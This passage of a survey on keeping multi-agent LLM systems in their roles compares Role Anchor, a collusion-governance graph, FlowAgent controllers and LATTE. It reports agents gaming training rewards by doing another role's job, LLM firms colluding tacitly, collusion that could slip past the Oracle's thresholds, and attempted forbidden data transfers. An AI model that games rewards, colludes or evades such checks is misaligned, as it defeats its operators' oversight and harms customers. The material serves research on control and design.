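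The second team answers questions that take several steps. The Decomposer, a model with 7 billion parameters, reads some passages and splits the question into simpler ones. The Solver, a model with half a billion parameters, answers them in order. In one example, the question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The Decomposer's first sub-question should be where Imperial is, and the later ones should refer to the answer as "#1". Instead, the Decomposer found the answer in the passages and wrote "Pecos County, Texas" into the later sub-questions, so the Solver had less to work out.

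The share of sub-questions that contained an answer of this kind rose from 14% before training to 60% by the end. It tripled in a single round of training shortly before the halfway point. The team's accuracy rose from 24% to 55%.

Both teams kept to their order of work. The Decomposer always wrote sub-questions and the Solver always answered them, so a state machine that checked only the order would have detected no error. The same could happen at the refund desk if the company trained its agents only on whether the final decision was correct. The Retriever might learn to add "eligible for a refund" to the order record, and the Verifier might learn to copy it without checking anything, even though the program still called the Verifier before every payment.

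### Putting the role back into the score

Cao and colleagues' remedy, Role Anchor, adds a penalty to the training score. It compares the model's predictions under two prompts, the role prompt and a neutral one that leaves out the role's restrictions. For each possible next token *v*, the effect of the role prompt is

*u*(*v*) = log *p*(*v* | role prompt) − log *p*(*v* | neutral prompt).

A positive *u* means the role prompt makes the token more likely. The program calculates *u* for the five most likely tokens and subtracts the average of these values, because adding the same amount to every token's *u* would not change the model's choices. It does the same with a frozen copy of the model from before training. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two sets of values. Training maximises the reward minus *λ* times the penalty, so a larger *λ* holds the model more firmly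 to its role.

| Team and measure | Trained on answers alone | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader: correct answers | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader: follows the altered passage | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader: correct with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| Decomposer: correct answers | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposer: sub-questions that contain an answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |

The Reader's loss of accuracy amounts to about 12 of 176 test questions. Anchoring may not actually reduce accuracy. In a separate comparison of anchor strengths, the weakest anchor raised accuracy from 34% to 41% and also made the Reader follow the passages more often.

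With Role Anchor, the Decomposer lost 86% of its improvement from training, averaged over three training runs. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement had come from the Decomposer doing the Solver's job. This is plausible, since the Solver was so weak, but the penalty may also have blocked some legitimate learning. With the anchor, successive changes to the Decomposer pointed in almost unrelated directions. The researchers take this to mean that little else was left to learn, but it could equally mean that the penalty disrupted the learning.

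In principle, an agent trained with Role Anchor could still drift from its role, because the method preserves the difference that the role prompt makes and not the behaviour itself. Suppose at some point the Decomposer either names the county or writes "#1", and names the county 13% of the time under the role prompt and 21% under the neutral one. If training raised these figures to 63% and 75%, the ratio of the odds would be the same and the penalty would be zero, although the Decomposer would usually break its role. The counts of inserted answers show that this didn't happen here, but a designer would need similar tests to rule it out. Role Anchor also needs access to the model's weights, so a company that uses a model through an API can't apply it.

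### When does the lost role matter?

A Reader that answers from memory does well until the facts change. If the shop shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14, a Verifier trained on the old policy might keep approving refunds in the third week, even when given the new policy.

Code could prevent some of this. It could reject any sub-question that contains a place or person not named in the original question, which would have caught "Pecos County". It could also stop the Decomposer from seeing the passages, though Cao and colleagues did not test either measure. The Reader is harder to check because its "yes" looks the same whether it came from the passage or from memory, and only a test with altered evidence can distinguish the two.

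An agent can also stop performing its role without any gain in accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a planner and a reasoner that take turns on maths problems. After training on the final answer, the reasoner often copied the planner or returned a blank, and the planner did nearly all the work. Accuracy on 500 problems was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. They traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. When two attempts have the same result, the shorter one therefore has more influence on training. This favours a reasoner that contributes nothing, because its attempts are short. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but only partly restored the reasoner's influence. Correcting the formula and rewarding useful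 contributions, among other changes, raised accuracy to 78.4%.

It may be better to reward the role directly. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a single agent that looks up and cites medical evidence. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims not supported by a citation also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. They then rewarded a correct answer only if a separate model judged that each claim followed from a source cited for it, and gave smaller rewards for good searches. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. Unlike the Decomposer, this agent had a legitimate way to earn the reward. A Verifier could similarly earn credit for a correct verdict only when it cites the policy clause that decides the case.

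Some designers don't want to preserve assigned roles. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training every agent on one shared reward and letting the agents learn how to divide the work. That is reasonable if only the result matters, which isn't the case at the refund desk.

### A market with a rulebook in code

Unlike Role Anchor, which changes the model, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) changes only what the models can earn. The agents run two competing firms in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total production rises. Each agent's role is to maximise its own firm's profit while competing independently. Leaving that role means colluding with the rival, which is more profitable.

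The market has two products. Firm 1 can make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. In the earlier experiment that this one copies, the price of each product was $100 minus half the total quantity of that product. With these figures, two competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products would sell for about $63, and each firm would earn about $1,440 a round. If each firm instead made only its cheaper product, and made 60 units of it, the price would rise to $70 and each would earn $1,800. The agents can't send each other messages, but they see past prices and quantities and keep notes between rounds, so they can end up dividing the market this way without agreeing to it.

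Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, every prompt included a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production, and a warning that someone might be monitoring the agents' decisions. In the third, a program ran a "governance graph", which assigns each firm one of five states.

| State | What happens to the firm | How it can leave |
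|---|---|---|
| Active | It trades normally | A detected violation leads to Warning |
| Warning | It gets a notice but pays nothing | The warning expires, or continued signs of collusion lead to Fined |
| Fined | It loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Clean rounds lead to Active, a credit leads to Credited, and persistent coordination may lead to Suspended |
| Credited | It is briefly on probation | It returns to Active, or to Warning after another violation |
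| Suspended | It may not produce anything for a fixed number of rounds | The suspension expires |

A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of improvement, and spending one lowers its rate of fine by one level.

A program called the Oracle detects violations without using a language model. It looks for firms that sharply change their output in the same direction at the same time, quantities that stay unusually similar over several rounds, products that one firm dominates, and firms that concentrate on one product. If a measure crosses its threshold, the Oracle opens a case. Another program, the Controller, then moves the firm to a new state if the graph contains that transition, applies the penalty and records it in a permanent log.

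Unlike the state machines that control a sequence of work, the graph lets a firm choose any quantity except during a suspension, but makes some choices expensive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say collusion is deterred when *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, collusion adds about $360 a round and the lowest fine, 35% of $1,800, is $630, so that fine would be enough if it followed collusion at least 57% of the time.

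### Collusion under each regime

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with each of the others. Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of the six pairings.

They graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by comparing two measures with their values under competition. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so it is 0.5 for an equal split between two firms and 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is the variation in a firm's output across the two products, divided by its average output. In the example, dividing the market completely raises concentration from 0.54 to 1, an 86% increase that counts as severe.

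| Measure | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The average grade was lower with the graph in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no consistent effect. It lowered the average grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for the pair of Grok agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for the pair of GPT-5 Mini agents.

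The graph imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Collusion became less severe, but reading the rules was not enough to make the agents comply.

### Is it the code or the fines?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions don't reliably bind agents under pressure to make a profit, but that public rules with automatic consequences can. Their experiment supports this for the two setups they compared. However, only the graph came with fines, so the experiment doesn't show what the coded states contributed. A fine whenever concentration passed a threshold, without any states or transitions, might have worked as well.

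The graph also came with better instructions. Each round, a notice gave the agent its current status, its rival's status and any fines, and advised it to diversify across products, while the prohibition never changed. Some of the agents may just have followed the more specific advice, as the agents in the purchasing experiment did when a directive replaced a checklist.

The measure of success is also a problem, because the collusion grade depends on concentration and specialisation, the same two quantities the Oracle monitors. Firms could satisfy both by making some of each product while still keeping total output low and prices high. Profits fell by 16% compared with no rules, but the fines account for part of that fall. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that outcomes alone can't show collusion because it depends on how firms would react if a rival stopped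 colluding. Each firm in this market also has an innocent reason to specialise, since one product is cheaper for it to make.

A related experiment suggests the size of the fines matters. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices while a third copy, the "Warden", could fine them. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the agents scored 0.44 without the Warden and 0.39 with it. They note the governance graph achieved more, though profits stayed above the competitive level in both experiments. The Warden's fines were typically only a few per cent of profits, while colluding accounted for about 18% of what the agents earned, so by the deterrence condition the fines should not work. This suggests incentives explain much of the graph's success,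 although the Warden also relied on a model's judgement instead of fixed thresholds.

Fines deter only agents whose goals depend on money. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Its profile instructed it to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. An Executor at the refund desk has no profits to lose, so a fine would not deter it unless its prompt gave it a goal that the fine would harm. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that the governance graph and similar measures act on collusion while it is forming, so it is unclear how well they would break up an established cartel.

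Written prohibitions do sometimes work. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told GPT-5-mini agents in a pricing game to avoid collusion. Prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, near the cost of production. They ran each condition only five times, but the result contrasts sharply with the Cournot result for the same model, possibly because an agent that sets prices can obey by cutting them, while a Cournot agent has to give up some production of its cheaper product. The prompt also pushed prices too low, since firms that sell almost at cost aren't maximising profit either.

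When Riemer and colleagues told their small model to avoid collusion, its profits fell and the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, leaving both the firms and their customers worse off. Similar prompts worked better with GPT-5.4.

### Rules in code without fines

An experiment that isolates the effect of code has to make leaving the role attractive and block it without a fine. Anto and Vazquez came close in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, which tested a hard veto on prices in a two-firm market. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under the veto and both milder measures.

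Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, used a task closer to the refund desk. A planning agent has a confidential file and must choose a specialist to work on it. It may always choose a colleague inside the organisation. Using an outside specialist is worth 10 points but needs approval, and getting approval reduces the value to 9. X lowered the value of doing the work internally from 10 to 2 in steps, and ran 384 trials under each set of rules, with four models.

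| Rules | Forbidden transfers | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule and original permission in the prompt | 7 | 93.5% |
| Code that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Code that checks the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

Without any rule, the share of forbidden transfers rose from 0% to 20.8% as the internal option lost value. With the detailed prompt, agents never attempted a forbidden transfer. With code that checked the original permission, agents attempted forbidden transfers in 51 trials, and the code blocked every attempt. In 44 of those trials, the agent then finished the task in a permitted way.

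The weaker code failed because it relied on a label that could change during the work even when the original restriction still applied. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 failures, and two of the other models had none.

X warns that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of putting rules in code instead of language, because the agents also received different information about the rules. The tasks were short and artificial, and even with no violations in 384 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. With the prompt alone, any such violation would be a completed transfer.

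## What flexibility is lost

Code that blocks forbidden steps can also block reasonable ones. Customers ask for things the designer of a fixed procedure did not foresee, and some jobs don't fit any order of steps chosen in advance. Someone also has to add and maintain the procedure's paths.

### A customer who changes her mind

The refund desk's state machine has three working states, Find, Check and Pay, and no transition from Check back to Find, so it can't look up a different order once it starts checking. Suppose the customer gives the number of an order for a kettle, then writes, while the Verifier is comparing the record with the policy, that she meant a toaster from another order. If the Verifier ignores her message and approves the refund, the desk refunds the kettle instead of the toaster. If it replies that it needs a different record, its answer begins with neither "approve" nor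 "refuse", so the program keeps calling it until the run reaches its limit of ten transitions.

She could change the order in any of the three working states, so allowing this takes three new transitions, one from each state to Find. A question about how long refunds take needs six more, three into a new state called Answer and three back, because the desk has to answer it and then carry on from the same place. These two kinds of interruption raise the number of transitions in the table from seven to 16.

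In a procedure with *n* working states, each kind of interruption that restarts the work adds *n* transitions, and each kind that returns to the interrupted state adds 2*n*. Adding one of each to the 55-node insurance flowchart that Dennis and colleagues tested would require as many as 165 more transitions. Letting customers jump from any step to any other would take *n*(*n* − 1) transitions, or 2,970 for that flowchart.

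A programmer doesn't have to write these out one by one. As in SHERPA, one transition can cover several states, and a variable can store the state to return to. The count better indicates how many cases the designer has to think through, and some of them are dangerous. A transition from Answer to Pay adds a second way into Pay, so the Executor can now run without an approval immediately before it. If the customer's question arrives while the Executor is paying, the desk could answer it, return to Pay and pay her again.

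Leaving the procedure in the prompt avoids the extra transitions, but the model still has to find its place after an interruption. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with voice agents that customers interrupted partway through a procedure. The customer might correct an earlier detail, raise something unrelated, object, try to hurry the agent, volunteer information or just say "mm-hm". A model judge passed the agent's next reply only if it met every criterion for that kind of interruption. Across 428 interruptions, the pass rates of the 27 model configurations ranged from 40% to 70%.

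Some of these failures don't mean the agent lost its place. After an "mm-hm", for example, it had to continue its sentence exactly where it had stopped, and OpenAI's models did so less than a third of the time. Tang and colleagues also didn't test a version in which code kept track of the step, so their results don't show whether that would help.

### Preconditions and controllers

Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *FLOWAGENT*, tried to combine the freedom of a prompt with some of the control of code. They write each procedure in a Procedure Description Language, which mixes ordinary language with program-like text. The file describes the usual order of work, but it also gives each tool or type of answer its own preconditions, the steps that must come first. For a hospital appointment, the main ones are:

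- Checking that the hospital exists has no preconditions.
- Checking the department requires the hospital check.
- Searching for free appointments requires both checks.
- Booking an appointment requires the search.
- Announcing the result requires the booking.

The model reads the whole file and chooses what to do next. Pieces of code called controllers act before and after that choice:

1. The customer sends a message.
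2. The pre-decision controllers add advice to the model's input, for example that it can't search for appointments yet.
3. The model proposes a reply or a tool call.
4. The post-decision controllers reject the proposal if a precondition is unmet. Others limit repeated tool calls and the length of the conversation.
5. If the proposal passes, the program sends the reply, or runs the tool and lets the model continue. Otherwise the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

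If the attempts run out, the published algorithm sends the customer nothing, so a real desk would need a fallback message.

In one of the paper's examples, a patient switches from Hospital A to Hospital B halfway through. The agent checks the new hospital and continues, although nobody defined a path back to that step. In another, the patient asks for the result before the agent has booked anything, and the controllers stop the agent from inventing one.

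### How well this works

Shi and colleagues divide out-of-workflow queries into three types:

- In intent switching, the customer changes or cancels the request, as with the toaster.
- In procedure jumping, the customer skips a step or goes back to one, for instance by demanding payment before giving an order number.
- In irrelevant answering, the customer avoids the agent's question, perhaps by asking why couriers are always late.

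The FlowAgent paper tests its system on 26 procedures from SGD and 24 from STAR, two public collections of task conversations, and on six in-house procedures based on real business. One model played the customers, and another judged whether the customer had achieved the main goal. The baselines were three ReAct agents whose prompts gave the procedure in ordinary language, as code or as a flowchart. The table compares FlowAgent's success rate with that of the best baseline in each case.

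| Model and dataset | Ordinary conversations: best prompt | Ordinary conversations: FlowAgent | Out-of-workflow queries: best prompt | Out-of-workflow queries: FlowAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in-house | 62.5% | 67.7% | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o, STAR | 40.2% | 42.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o, SGD | 34.6% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2-72B, in-house | 41.7% | 44.3% | 17.1% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2-72B, STAR | 16.7% | 18.4% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
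| Qwen2-72B, SGD | 28.8% | 30.8% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

In ordinary conversations, FlowAgent had a small lead in five of the six comparisons. With out-of-workflow queries, it succeeded 1.4 to 2 times as often as the best prompt. Its success rate with GPT-4o still fell by more than half on every dataset, although Shi and colleagues describe the decline as slight. The share of sub-tasks it completed fell less, from 85% to 75% on the in-house procedures. Both models tested are well behind the current best.

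Most of the damage from an interruption probably came later, as the agent tried to finish the job, rather than in its reply to the interruption. In a separate test, Qwen2-72B received a correct conversation up to some point and had to produce only the next turn. On the in-house procedures, FlowAgent passed 72% of the out-of-workflow turns and 68% of the ordinary ones, partly because the out-of-workflow turns needed fewer tool calls.

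The scoring may also explain some of the failures. If a customer cancels a booking and the agent obeys, a judge who looks for the original goal could count that as a failure. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) avoids this problem by treating the customer's wishes as a set of goals. It updates the set when the customer adds, withdraws or replaces a goal, and grades the agent against the final set.

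The prompts also favoured FlowAgent on flexibility. The baseline agents were instructed to apologise when a question fell outside the procedure, while FlowAgent was instructed to keep the conversation fluent. This difference may explain part of FlowAgent's advantage.

Removing the controllers from FlowAgent is a fairer test of what they contribute. These are the success rates with out-of-workflow queries:

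| Version | In-house | STAR | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and blocking | 57.3% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Advice only | 55.7% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| No controllers | 43.8% | 12.5% | 7.7% |

The full system scores much higher here than in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why, so these figures should be compared only with one another. Together, the controllers added 9 to 14 points. Advice accounted for most of the gain on the in-house and STAR procedures, and blocking accounted for nearly all of it on SGD. Blocking never lowered the success rate, even though these customers kept departing from the procedure. A hard rule about preconditions therefore seems to reduce flexibility only slightly when the model can otherwise choose its own path.

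Shi and colleagues' argument against graphs is weaker. They say that rule-based systems such as Dify and Coze need too many extra transitions to handle interruptions, but they never tested one. All their baselines kept the procedure in the prompt, so their experiments show that controllers improve on a prompt but leave open whether preconditions work better than a well-designed graph. Liguori's library graph failed 98 of 100 requests that its design left out, which shows that graphs can have this problem, though not how hard the missing path would have been to add.

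### Work whose order nobody knows in advance

Someone repairing a program can't list the steps in advance, as a shop can for a refund, because each test result may change what to do next. Mieczkowski and colleagues designed LATTE for this kind of work. A Lead and four Workers share a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, which they revise as they go. Workers can add subtasks when they discover more work, and an idle Worker can claim any subtask once the subtasks it depends on are finished. The Lead can assign work, take back a stalled subtask, request a check or declare a subtask finished.

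They used three tasks:

- In data analysis, the team received 400 employee records with obscure column names and had to find three planted patterns, such as a link between low satisfaction and leaving.
- In debugging, it had to repair eight planted faults in a signal-processing library, with the tests available throughout.
- In library extension, it had to extend two parts of a text-processing library and write six new ones. Unlike the other tasks, this one specified all the required functions in advance.

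The comparison included MetaGPT's original procedure, a version of LATTE whose graph could not change after planning, a leader with four workers but no graph, and five equal agents. Each team attempted each task 20 times, ten with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten with GPT-5.2. Token counts and times are averages across the three tasks for the runs the researchers counted as successful.

| Team | Data analysis | Debugging | Library extension | Tokens per run | Minutes per run |
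|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 96% | 100% | 40% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| LATTE with a frozen graph | 88% | 44% | 40% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| Leader and workers | 94% | 90% | 23% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Equal agents | 93% | 100% | 27% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| MetaGPT | 75% | 32% | 6% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

MetaGPT's low scores have several causes. Mieczkowski and colleagues ran recent models on its original code, which dates from April to August 2023. MetaGPT also put some files where its Architect's design specified instead of where the task required them, so a test could miss working code.

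A newer version could fix both of those problems, but MetaGPT's procedure is also poorly suited to these tasks. MetaGPT finishes its planning documents before any agent runs code. That order makes sense for a new game, but in a repair the agents have to commit to a plan before they have found what is broken.

The frozen graph is a better test of what a fixed plan loses, because it uses the same models and much of the same software as the changing graph. On library extension, where the team knew the structure from the start, it was as accurate as the changing graph but used 43% more tokens. On debugging, it scored 56 points lower.

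Even in this comparison, the two versions differed in more than whether the plan could be revised. In the frozen version, Workers couldn't claim subtasks and the Lead couldn't reassign stalled ones. The Workers' prompt also still contained an instruction to add a follow-up task if the tests failed, although the program had disabled that action. The 56-point gap therefore probably overstates the benefit of revising the plan.

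The five equal agents had no plan in code, and their average accuracy was 73.9%, not significantly below LATTE's 79.7%. But they used nearly three times as many tokens and overwrote one another's work about 35 times per run, compared with four for LATTE. A flexible plan seems to have prevented a lot of wasted work without making the results much more accurate. LATTE's Workers all had the same job, so the experiment doesn't test whether a flexible plan keeps specialised agents in role.

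Revising a plan also takes effort. LATTE's Lead was active in 31% of rounds, compared with 15% when the graph was frozen, and Mieczkowski and colleagues warn that the extra effort may not be worthwhile for short or simple tasks. A refund is short and its steps are known, so it resembles library extension more than debugging. The refund desk would therefore gain little from agents that redesign its procedure for every customer.

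### What the looser designs give up

Preconditions let the customer take the steps in more than one order, but the wrong event can satisfy them. FlowAgent's preconditions name a step without its details or result. Suppose the Verifier approves the kettle and the customer then switches to the toaster. A rule that payment requires approval would let the Executor pay for the toaster, because an approval has taken place. A state machine that returned to Find when the customer switched would force a new check.

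The hospital example has the same weakness. Once the agent has checked Hospital A, the precondition is met for Hospital B too, so a second check happens only if the model follows the written procedure. The refund desk can prevent this by tying each approval to an order number and an amount. *WISE-Flow* (2026) describes an even looser design that only shows the agent possible next steps, with their prerequisites marked as met or unmet.

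With a general state for unforeseen requests, the designer doesn't have to add a path for each kind of question. FlowAgent, for example, has an answer type with no preconditions for questions outside the workflow. But code has little control over what the model writes in such a state. At the refund desk, a model that was supposed to explain delivery times could promise the customer a refund.

FlowAgent's precondition on announcing results is meant to prevent this. However, in the published prompt, the model names the tool to call but not the type of answer it is giving, so it is unclear how the code would recognise an announcement. It would be safer to withhold the payment tool in the general state and have a program write every message about a decision from the recorded verdict.

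When agents revise their plans at run time, developers can't inspect every path beforehand. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that a program can extract a fixed graph from the source code. A company could then check, before serving any customers, whether any path reaches payment without approval. In LATTE, most of the graph doesn't exist until the work has begun.

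LATTE's rules keep the graph free of cycles, but they don't protect any particular step. If the refund desk used it, the Lead could declare the Verifier's check finished without the Verifier's agreement, and the payment step would become available. Asking for an extra check might not help. According to the Lead's prompt, later subtasks must wait for such a check, but the published definition of the operation adds no dependency to enforce this. A designer could reserve approval and payment as steps that no agent may alter, and let the agents plan the rest.

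*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar range of choices for personal assistants. In the strictest version, each request runs one tested workflow, and the assistant waits or refuses if none fits. A looser version chains several workflows together, which handles more requests, though the combination may be untested. In the loosest version, the assistant improvises immediately while other agents build a proper workflow for next time, so the first person to make a given request gets no more protection than from an ordinary agent.

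The paper argues for a design and reports no experiments, but its scale is useful because one system can operate at different points on it for different tasks. The refund desk could improvise when a customer asks about delivery times but refuse any payment that doesn't fit a tested workflow.

### The work of maintaining the paths

Paths also need upkeep when policies, tools or customers' habits change. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examined 944 problem reports from 21 projects, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev. The largest group, 22.0%, concerned orchestration and execution. It included 62 reports about coordination and handovers and 40 about steps that ran in the wrong order or not at all. In one, a component that should have run several agents in sequence stopped after the first. Only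 3.8% of the reports concerned roles. Another 13.2% requested features, most often more ways to customise the system.

Developers have trouble with the order of work, but these figures count reports, not hours. Some of the faults involve models choosing the next agent, and there was no comparison with prompt-only systems. *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (2025) found that reports about enforcing policies and templates rose steadily, while reports of runtime failures peaked and then fell.

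*A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) gives the most direct figures on working time. At PayPal, Daunis stored workflows as data that a general program reads, much as SHERPA does with its state machines, and compared this with writing them into the application's code. With the workflows stored as data, adding a tool or changing a workflow took 2.0 hours instead of 8.5, and building the system took 16 hours instead of 48.

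These are preliminary results from online shopping, and Daunis doesn't report how many changes went into the averages. The result suggests that a better format can remove much of the maintenance work, but it doesn't show that code is easier to maintain than a prompt, because both versions kept the workflow in a program.

*Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) gives ease of editing as one reason to prefer an agent with written instructions over a fixed graph, since experts who can't program can read and change the instructions. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. Testing a change may take longer than writing it, because when a model reads the whole procedure at every step, a new sentence could affect what it does at any of them. In a graph, a new transition out of Check doesn't change what the program does in Find.

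Software that gives the model more freedom still needs maintenance. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) studied the programs that run coding agents and found that four mature ones took in 13 to 34 changes a day while the number of unresolved problem reports grew.

Models could do some of the upkeep, but they make mistakes in it, just as they do when compiling state machines from a user's plan. In *Chat2Workflow* (2026), models built visual workflows and then revised them over several rounds of requests. Most models' workflows got worse as the changes accumulated, although the later declines were smaller. A company that lets a model maintain its refund procedure should therefore rerun all its tests after each revision, including those for paths the revision wasn't supposed to change.

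The refund desk sends requests without a path of their own to Staff. Every unusual case then takes an employee's time, but the table stays small enough to check by eye. Adding a path makes sense once a request is common enough that the path would save more time than it takes to design, test and maintain.
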